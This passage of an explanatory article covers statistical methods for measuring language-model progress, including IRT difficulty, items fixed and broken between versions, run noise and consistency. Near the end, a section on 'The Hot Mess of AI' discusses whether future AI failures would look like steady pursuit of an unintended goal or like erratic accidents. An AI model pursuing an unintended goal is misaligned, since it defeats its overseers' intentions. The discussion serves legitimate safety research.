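Fitting can start with every ability and difficulty at zero. A model that passes more items than the formula predicts gets a higher ability $\theta$, and an item that more models fail than predicted gets a higher difficulty $b$. The adjustments continue until they no longer improve the fit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, so researchers have to choose the zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

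If no model has ever passed an item, the data give no finite estimate of its $b$, because every increase in $b$ improves the fit. Researchers usually get a finite estimate by adding a prior, a mild assumption that most values lie near the middle of the scale. The estimate for such an item then comes mostly from the prior, since the data show only that the item is hard for every model in the table.

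Difficulty is also hard to estimate for items that models almost never pass. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), by Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, measures how much one answer reveals about a model's ability with the standard formula $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success and $a$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is largest when $p$ is 50%. At 5%, an answer carries about a fifth as much information. The same formula applies to estimating an item's difficulty, so the estimates are least certain for the items that the argument about hard failures depends on.

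Difficulty estimates are very stable for ordinary items and large tables. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU's 14,042 test questions. When they split the models into two random halves and estimated the difficulties separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. However, the halves are less independent than a random split suggests, since the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

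A simpler measure of difficulty is the share of models that fail an item. If every model has attempted every item, this failure rate puts the items in the same order as the one-parameter model does. For some purposes it also works about as well. When Dhar and colleagues picked half of a benchmark's items to stand in for the whole, choosing by average accuracy preserved the ranking of models about as well as choosing by one-parameter difficulty.

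Failure rates are less useful when different models have attempted different items. An item that 60% of weak models fail is easier than one that 60% of strong models fail, but both have the same failure rate. Rates also depend on which models are in the table, so adding a dozen strong ones lowers every rate even though the items are the same. And a forecaster searching for stuck classes needs to know how often a model of a given ability will pass an item, which can't be worked out from the failure rate alone.

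### Finding a class that improves too little

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a new model has not improved at chemistry. A benchmark has 40 chemistry items, all with an estimated difficulty of 0 based on earlier models' answers. The evaluator estimates ability from all the other items and gets −1 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The old model should then pass about 11 of the 40 chemistry items and the new one about 29. Suppose the new model passes only 15. The standard error of the predicted count is about 2.8, so chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of 14, even allowing for some error in the estimated abilities.

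Psychometricians call this kind of discrepancy differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of passing it. A difference in average scores is not enough. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, reports that closed models average 78% and open-weight models 51% on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, but an item shows DIF only if a gap remains between models of equal ability. For a study of progress, the two groups would be older and newer models. A small new model often has about the same overall ability as a large old one, so comparing such pairs can show which items are unusually hard or easy for the newer generation.

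If the groups have no members of equal ability, researchers can compare them using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. Dhar and colleagues did this to find questions that become harder or easier in translation. As anchors, they chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the remaining items. Difficulty had shifted significantly for 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU. Swahili had the highest share on MMLU, at 69%. Even a faithful copy of a benchmark can therefore contain many items whose relative difficulty has changed.

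This method measures improvement only relative to the anchors, so if hard items improve less than the anchors, it could equally mean that the anchors improved too much. If the anchors have leaked into training data, the method overestimates the newer model's ability and predicts scores that are too high for all other items. Uncontaminated items then look stuck even though the model improved on them normally. DIF analysis can't identify the cause of a difference, so someone still has to read the items and the answers.

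### More than one ability

Multidimensional IRT replaces the single ability with several. Each model has a list of abilities $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_d$, each item has weights $K_1, \dots, K_d$ for how much it draws on them, and the log-odds of success are

$$a\,(\Theta_1K_1 + \dots + \Theta_dK_d - b).$$

*Beyond Scores* (2026) gives each of 41 models a profile of 35 mathematical abilities, using a table of which abilities each question requires. In such profiles, a type of error that persists appears as an ability that rises more slowly than the others.

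Researchers disagree about whether a single ability score is enough to describe a language model. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that it may be, because all language models first learn the same task, predicting internet text. Paquin and Jain's results come close to supporting this. They estimated one ability score for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest, and the two correlated at 0.965.

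That correlation offers limited reassurance because the 1,000 models range from a few million parameters to over 180 billion, and nearly any two skills would rise together across such a range. The difference between the two measures matters more among the best models. Paquin and Jain found that choosing the top 50 by overall score misses about 22% of the top 50 for science and mathematics.

Prediction is a more direct test. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and tried to predict how a new model would score on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted. After seeing the model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, the version of their formula with several abilities was off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and did better than the version with one ability. The formula still includes a general ability that affects every item, and they left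 reasoning models out of the main analysis. The best description so far seems to be a strong general ability plus smaller specific ones.

### A map of models and items

A different way to find unusual groups is to let them emerge from the answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, from November 2026, uses the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places models and items as points on a shared map:

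$$\text{log-odds of success} = \theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert.$$

The last term is the distance between model $m$ and item $i$. A model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would predict, and worse on distant ones. Items on which the same models do unexpectedly badly end up near each other, without anyone defining the group in advance.

The researchers fitted the map to the answers of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. To check that it captured more than noise, they hid a tenth of the answers from 100 of the models and predicted them. The baseline was demanding because it already allowed each model to be better or worse at each combination of task and correct answer. Over ten such tests, adding the map lowered the average log loss from 0.3538 to 0.3320 and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities)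 from 0.1118 to 0.1047. The drop in log loss means that the typical probability the formula gave to the actual outcome rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain is real but small, and it applies only to missing answers from known models on known items, so it doesn't show that the map would predict where a new model will improve.

The groups on the map reflected the items' correct answers rather than the skills they tested. In a task about following directions, the items formed one cluster of 145 whose correct answer is "No" and another of 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and another did the reverse. If the second model were the successor of the first, a breakdown of the gain would show one class of failures completely fixed and another newly created, though probably only the habit of answering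 "Yes" or "No" had changed. An evaluator who finds a class of failures that isn't improving should check what its items have in common, including their correct answers.

### Where a measure of difficulty can come from

Besides model responses, evaluators have used human working time, expert ratings and features of the item itself to estimate difficulty. METR, for example, fits a logistic curve like the one above, with human working time in place of $b$.

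Text features are weak predictors of a question's difficulty. Paquin and Jain measured nine properties of each MMLU question, such as the depth of its sentence structure and the share of names in it. Together, these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. A neural network given the whole question and its options explained about 13%, roughly the same as the subject alone.

Language models' ratings are also an unreliable measure of how difficult items are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models tend to agree with each other about which questions are hard, but that their ratings tend to diverge from how students perform, partly because a capable model is bad at predicting what a weak student would get wrong.

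The most thorough comparison between human and model difficulty is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). It fits the one-parameter model to answers from more than 4,000 AI models on each of six datasets of school science, mathematics and reasoning questions, and compares the resulting difficulty estimates with human measures such as grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in the mathematics dataset MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of word problems. Neither relationship held across datasets, since the number of steps correlated at −0.08 with difficulty in MATH, and answer length at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

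So a claim that "hard" failures persist can be true if "hard" means hard for models but false if it means hard for people. The tenth of a dataset that models find hardest may include some of the easiest questions for people. However, the study used short questions and did not test working time as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, developers' estimates of repair time separated the tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually solved from those it usually failed. Human working time may predict difficulty for models on long tasks with many steps better than grade level does on exam questions.

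### Does improvement spread between levels?

The IRT prediction rests on the assumption that whatever improves a model improves it at every level of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues tested something close to this. They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by model-based difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and measured the change on the other nine.

In general, the larger the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions, the smaller the gain, and at large gaps some models did worse than before training. Training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions helped with other easy questions, but the gains faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upward. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. There were exceptions, such as GSM8K, where the gains carried over to other difficulty levels moderately well in Qwen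 models but hardly at all in Llama models.

This is good evidence that a uniform rise in ability isn't automatic. If a developer adds only easy training material, an evaluator should expect hard items to fall behind the IRT prediction. But the experiment used models of at most 14 billion parameters and light extra training, in some cases on little more than 100 questions. A new generation of a leading model differs from the last in its data, size and training methods, and its training material covers many levels of difficulty, so its improvement could be much more even across items.

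### The circularity objection

If a "hard" item is one that most models fail, then it is true by definition that models still fail the hard items. A sceptic could therefore say that IRT has only relabelled the failures.

The objection holds when the difficulties come from the same models whose progress is being measured, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study. It is much weaker when the difficulties come from one set of models and are tested on another. Kordi and colleagues ran this test on the Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate the difficulties, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest. If different items had been hard for these models, the old difficulties would have been useless for predicting their results.

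Qwen3 resembles the models used to produce the difficulty estimates, so the check is weaker evidence about a system built differently, and Kordi and colleagues caution that changes in models' capabilities could change which tasks are difficult. A difficulty of 2 also doesn't explain why models tend to fail an item, whereas an estimate of human time is at least based on something outside the models. Where possible, an evaluator should use both measures and see whether the same class lags on each.

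### Items that better models get wrong

All the one-ability formulas above imply that a more able model is at least as likely to pass any given item as a less able one. Zhou and colleagues say this generally holds for language model benchmarks. In September 2026, Hu, Liang and colleagues tested it item by item in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* and found many exceptions.

They used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, ranked by measured performance on each benchmark rather than by size. Each model answered every item 20 times. They then used a statistical test to flag items on which success did not rise steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag only about 5% of the items on which success did rise steadily. They repeated the procedure with six Qwen2.5 models and with a group of models from several developers.

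| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |

On MATH, the share of flagged items is barely above what chance would produce, so the assumption holds well. On GPQA, it fails for about half the items. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items and found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own processing of the MATH answers. The jump on GSM8K from 4% to 28% in the mixed group suggests that models' specializations can also produce reversals. Guessing may contribute too. On a hard multiple-choice question, a weak model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, while a stronger one may choose the same tempting wrong option every time.

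A single difficulty value is misleading for such items, so a breakdown that relies on one will contain errors for GPQA that it would not contain for MATH. In the same study, 62% of the items in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, showed no overall upward trend across the six Qwen3 models. Some of these items could be stuck, and others may be far too hard or too easy for every model in the series. The data aren't enough to distinguish a stuck item from one that only a much better model would solve.

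### The same idea for whole benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely cited measure of overall AI progress, applies the two-parameter formula to benchmarks instead of items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's own items are spread in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores shoot up once models reach that level, and if they range from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly.

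The index can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. As with items, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

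A rise in the index implies a particular gain on each benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If it gained 20 points on both, its gain on ARC-AGI would be far below the expected 47 points. The test for a stuck class makes the same comparison, but for a group of items instead of a benchmark.

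The predictions are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the data come from the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty, so models may do well on a new benchmark sooner than the index suggests.

Giving each model one number assumes that a single ability drives all the scores. The evidence supports this reasonably well as an approximation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it was nearly as high between benchmarks of different types (0.68) as within a type (0.79). However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialized models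 may get a low index despite being very capable in their field, and two models with the same index can still differ on real work.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in the same data. One general component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second component, only borderline significant, separated models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It was named "Claudiness" because the first group were nearly all Claude models.

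Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the general component dominates. There may be one underlying ability, so that whatever improves a model improves it at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Past scores look about the same either way, but a class of failures that no developer works on would shrink along with the rest only if the first explanation is right. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

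## Items fixed, items broken and items solved only sometimes

Item response theory predicts which items a better model ought to pass. To find out which ones it did pass, an evaluator can compare the two models' answers item by item. Suppose an old model passes 60 of 100 items and its successor passes 70:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 52 | 8 (broken) | 60 |
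| Old model fails | 18 (fixed) | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The net gain is fixed items minus broken items, here 18 − 8 = 10. The models would have the same two scores if the new model had fixed 10 items and broken none, or fixed all 40 of the old model's failures and broken 30 other items.

The table also gives a more accurate error removal rate than the totals do. The new model passed 18 of the 40 items that the old one failed, which is 45%. The totals give 10 out of 40, or 25%.

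### Two negative flip rates

Researchers also call a broken item a negative flip, and they calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, divides the number of broken items by the total number of items, which gives 8% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items that the old model passed, which gives 8 out of 60, or 13.3%. The second rate is closer to what a user experiences, because it is the chance that something that used to work no longer does. The two rates differ most when the old model was weak. If the old model passed only 10 of the 100 items and the new model breaks 5 of those, the first rate is 5% and the second is 50%.

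Yan and colleagues compare the number of broken items with the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the example, the old model passes 60% of the items and the new one fails 30%, so unrelated errors would break 18% of them. The 8 items that broke are 44% of that number.

Two models with the same score can differ on many items. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore break about 5% of the images and fix another 5%, with no change in the score. In another experiment, the researchers avoided many such breaks by penalizing the new model in training for departing from the old one, with a heavier penalty where the old one was right. The share of images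 that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, called the negative flip rate, fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate stayed at about 30%.

### How many items an update breaks

Sheng and Lu counted broken items for five updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They used six benchmarks and took one answer per item from each model, with random sampling turned off.

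Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a net gain of about 63 questions. It failed 365 questions that Qwen2.5 had passed, so it must have passed about 428 that Qwen2.5 had failed. These fixed questions made up 24% of Qwen2.5's failures, while the net gain was equal to under 4% of those failures. In the most extreme case, Mistral's version 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that version 0.2 had solved, yet its score rose by 1.8 points.

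The table shows the range over the five updates. The last column gives the probability that the old model had been less confident on a randomly chosen broken item than on a randomly chosen item that the new model still passed. A value of 0.5 means that the old model's confidence did not predict which items would break.

| Benchmark | Share of the old model's successes that broke | Link with low confidence |
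|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 |

If a single ability explained all the results, broken items would mostly be hard ones that the old model had barely solved. This is roughly what happened on MMLU-Pro. On the programming benchmarks, the link between difficulty and breakage was weak or absent, and Sheng and Lu conclude that broken items are only partly the old model's hardest ones.

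That conclusion depends on confidence being a good measure of difficulty, which is doubtful for code, since a model can be highly confident in a program that is wrong. HumanEval also had only 10 to 17 broken items per update. Guessing probably inflates the multiple-choice figures, because an item counts as broken when a lucky guess turns into an unlucky one, even though the model has lost no ability. The models had to answer those questions without reasoning first, and their GPQA scores were close to the 25% expected from random choice.

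### Changes that chance produces

Running the same model twice also produces "fixed" and "broken" items. If a model passes an item with probability $p$, the chance that it passes the first time and fails the second is $p(1-p)$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Over a whole benchmark, the expected number of changes in each direction is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose the old model in the example always passes 45 items, always fails 25 and passes each of the other 30 half the time, which gives an average score of 60. A second run of the same model would on average fix 7.5 items and break 7.5. The 8 broken items in the first table could all be due to chance, but 18 fixed items are more than chance would normally produce.

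A new model can break items without being worse at any of them. If the success rate on an item rises from 50% with the old model to 80% with the new one, there is still a 10% chance that the old model passes and the new one fails.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of noise on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two harnesses at two settings of randomness, repeating each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Each combination's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change a word, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

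Between two runs of an unchanged model, the number of tasks that change result is much larger than the change in score. If the model passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the second run is expected to fix $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$ tasks and break the same number. If the tasks are independent, this sum is also the variance of the number of tasks passed. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the harness R2E-Gym, the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks, which gives a variance of about 56. A second run would therefore fix about 56 tasks and break about 56 others, while the score would typically change by about 2 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the true number could easily be 40 or 80. An evaluator who lists the tasks fixed by an update should first run the old model twice to see how many tasks appear fixed without one.

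### Testing the net gain

A paired test uses the items on which two models differ to judge whether a gain is real. It ignores the items that both models pass or both fail, and asks how often the remaining ones would split so unevenly if each were equally likely to go either way. With $F$ fixed and $B$ broken items, a quick version is

$$z = \frac{F-B}{\sqrt{F+B}},$$

where a value beyond about 1.96 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. For 18 fixed and 8 broken items, $z$ is 1.96, right on the line, and the exact calculation gives a probability of 8%. If the new model had fixed 10 and broken none, the probability would be 0.2%. With 40 fixed and 30 broken it would be 28%. The gain is 10 points in all three cases, so a reader can't judge whether it is real without knowing how many items changed.

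*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the difference between each pair with its standard error. Pairing the results this way reduces the variance of the comparison because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that for models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points without pairing and about 8 with it. Averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

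Wang separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and its variance is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the items, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering an item correctly. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set of equally good questions would have given a different score. More attempts reduce only prediction noise, but they help a lot because Wang found that prediction noise was the larger of the two for most pairs of models. An evaluator can ignore data noise when testing whether a model improved on these particular items, but must account for both when making a claim about hard tasks in general.

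### Repeating each item

A paired test on single attempts judges the total but can't show whether any particular item changed. That takes repeated attempts at the item by both models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had small Llama and Qwen models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, and borrowed a test from clinical psychology, where it serves to decide whether a single patient has improved by more than the measurement error:

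$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference, and an item counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 306 questions reliably improved, 254 reliably got worse, and the other 72% showed no reliable change. The score rose by 2.8 points. The threshold for a reliable change is lenient, because a change of two attempts in ten is enough, and a question near 50% can easily move that far by chance. But most of the changes were far bigger. In half of them, the change was at least nine attempts in ten, so the model went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, or the reverse.

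Cacioli also tested how well comparing single answers, with randomness switched off, identifies the items that changed between Llama 3 and 3.1. This method missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Sheng and Lu's counts use single answers and include the same pair of models, so some of their broken items are probably noise too.

The losses varied by subject. In physics, Llama 3.1 got worse on about three questions for every two it improved on, though it gained in law, economics and psychology. Qwen3 got worse in law but improved in physics, economics and psychology. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, reports a similar case with larger, newer models: MiMo v2.5 Pro scored higher overall than its predecessor but lower on programming graphics chips. A class of failures can therefore grow while the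 overall score rises, although AutoLab has only a few tasks in each category.

### Never solved and sometimes solved

Running a task several times also shows whether a model never solves it or solves it only sometimes. In an expense reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. A single run of each could have given both models the same score.

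Two measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k (with a caret) is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a model has solved an item in $c$ out of $m$ attempts, the estimates for that item are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ attempts. The benchmark's figure is the average over its items.

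The two measures respond to different stages of progress on an item:

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one of 5 succeeds | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pass@5 rises mostly when a model first becomes able to solve an item, and pass^5 rises mostly when the model stops making occasional mistakes. If a model still fails a hard task four times in five, someone who reports only pass@5 may call the task fixed, while someone who reports only pass^5 would see no progress.

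Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a simpler harness, solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, respectively.

These numbers can be used to roughly split the 29-point difference between the two models. On tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 65% of attempts on average and Devstral-2 in 83%. If Devstral-2 had solved its larger set of tasks with DeepSWE-preview's consistency, it would have scored about 50%. So about 15 points come from solving more tasks at least once and 14 from solving them more consistently. Counting the improvement in consistency first changes the split to 19 points from more tasks and 10 from consistency. Devstral-2 is not DeepSWE-preview's successor, but the same calculation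 works for two versions of one model, and it shows whether an update let the model solve new tasks or made it more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

Whether a model "never" solves an item depends on the number of attempts. A model that fails an item in all ten attempts may still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and one that fails in all three attempts may have a rate of up to 63%. The Doubao result therefore suggests a persistent failure but is far from proving one. To claim that a model cannot solve a class of hard items, an evaluator needs many attempts at each item, or many similar items.

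### Whether consistency keeps up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents become more dependable as fast as they become more capable. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

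The models' combined reliability score improved only a little over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Their stated confidence came to match their success rates noticeably better, but whether a model would succeed on the same task twice remained hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The measure of consistency can fall as a model improves, however. For a task with success rate $p$, Rabanser and colleagues compute $(2p-1)^2$, then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They designed the measure to be independent of accuracy, so that a weak but predictable agent can score highly. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on that task, and it returns to 1 only when it never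 fails.

Consistency can therefore stay flat while models make a lot of progress on hard tasks. If each new generation always solves some tasks that the last one solved only sometimes, and sometimes solves others that the last one always failed, the two effects can cancel out. Small models may score well on consistency partly because they probably have more tasks that they always fail. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

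Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell for others. One possible explanation is that weak models failed the hard tasks every time, while strong models solved them only sometimes. Pass^5 at each level would test this more directly, because it counts only tasks solved in all five attempts.

An agent that acts without supervision needs to succeed nearly every time, and the newest models in the study did not do so consistently, even on tasks they could solve. The study covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

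### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails an item on every attempt may give the same wrong answer each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

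$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

The simplest case is an item marked right or wrong, with success rate $p$. The expected squared error is $1-p$. It is the sum of a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, the same quantity that gives the expected number of items changing between two runs. Variance therefore makes up a fraction $p$ of the error. For example, variance is 90% of the error on an item the model passes nine times out of ten, and none of the error on an item it never passes.

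Hägele and colleagues use this squared-error version for SWE-bench, where they record which of a project's tests the model's code passes. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on the probability the model gives each option, which also takes into account whether the model keeps choosing the same wrong option. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and a set of AI safety questions. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times.

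The clearest result is that variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually involve longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was considerably less consistent but about as accurate.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more systematic, while on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Performance improved with size at every level of difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than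 their variance.

The study was meant to show how advanced AI might fail. The errors of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show up as bias, and those of a system that acts erratically would show up as variance. The researchers took their results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. The measure gives a share of the error, not its amount, so a model that hardly ever errs can still have very "incoherent" errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent". Small models may have a large bias because they lack ability, not because they pursue a wrong goal. The critics also thought the summary overstated the effect of size, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments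 on language models.

Hägele and colleagues replied that companies train their models to reduce total error, not to change the mix of error types, so it is useful to know which type will remain. They defended the finding on length as very robust and said that two of their three comparisons by size or intelligence showed more inconsistency at the high end. However, one of those two is a survey of people's opinions about how intelligent and coherent various animals, people, organizations and AI systems are. The researchers conceded that they had written the accompanying blog post hastily and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured. Their revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

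The critics are right that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can mislead. With right-or-wrong scoring, if a model goes from passing an item 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, its error-incoherence on that item also rises from 10% to 90%, even though its failures fall by almost nine tenths. The objection that harder tasks must produce more random mistakes is weaker, because the same formula gives items with lower success rates a lower error-incoherence. The formula therefore doesn't by itself make longer tasks look more inconsistent.

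Averaging can reduce inconsistent errors without a better model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average over its attempts.

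## Sorting errors by kind

Repeated attempts show how often a model fails an item, but not what went wrong. To find out, evaluators use an error taxonomy, a list of error types with rules for assigning each failure to one or more of them. They can then check whether a new model misreads data or calls the wrong tool less often than the old one did. The result is only as accurate as the labels, and even accurate labels are easy to misread when comparing models over time.

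### From failures to categories

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified failures by symptom and by cause, using problem reports that users of the open-weight models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had posted by April 2025. They began with 5,302 reports, kept the 2,176 that contained words such as "error" or "crash", and read those until they had 705 confirmed failures. Two researchers separately read a random fifth of the failures and noted what had gone wrong in each. The team grouped these notes into categories and tried the categories on fresh reports until no new categories appeared. They ended up with 33 symptoms, in four groups (crashes, hangs, wrong output and slow performance), and 27 causes.

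The next step was to write a guide with definitions and borderline examples. Six researchers practiced on 50 reports and discussed their differences. Two of them then labeled each of the 705 failures independently, and a senior researcher settled the disagreements.

Symptoms and causes need separate lists because the same symptom can have different causes. Of the 239 reports of wrong output, 67 came from incompatible software, 63 from incorrect settings and 41 from bugs in the code that prepares text for the model. So a count of wrong outputs is a poor measure of how badly the models reason.

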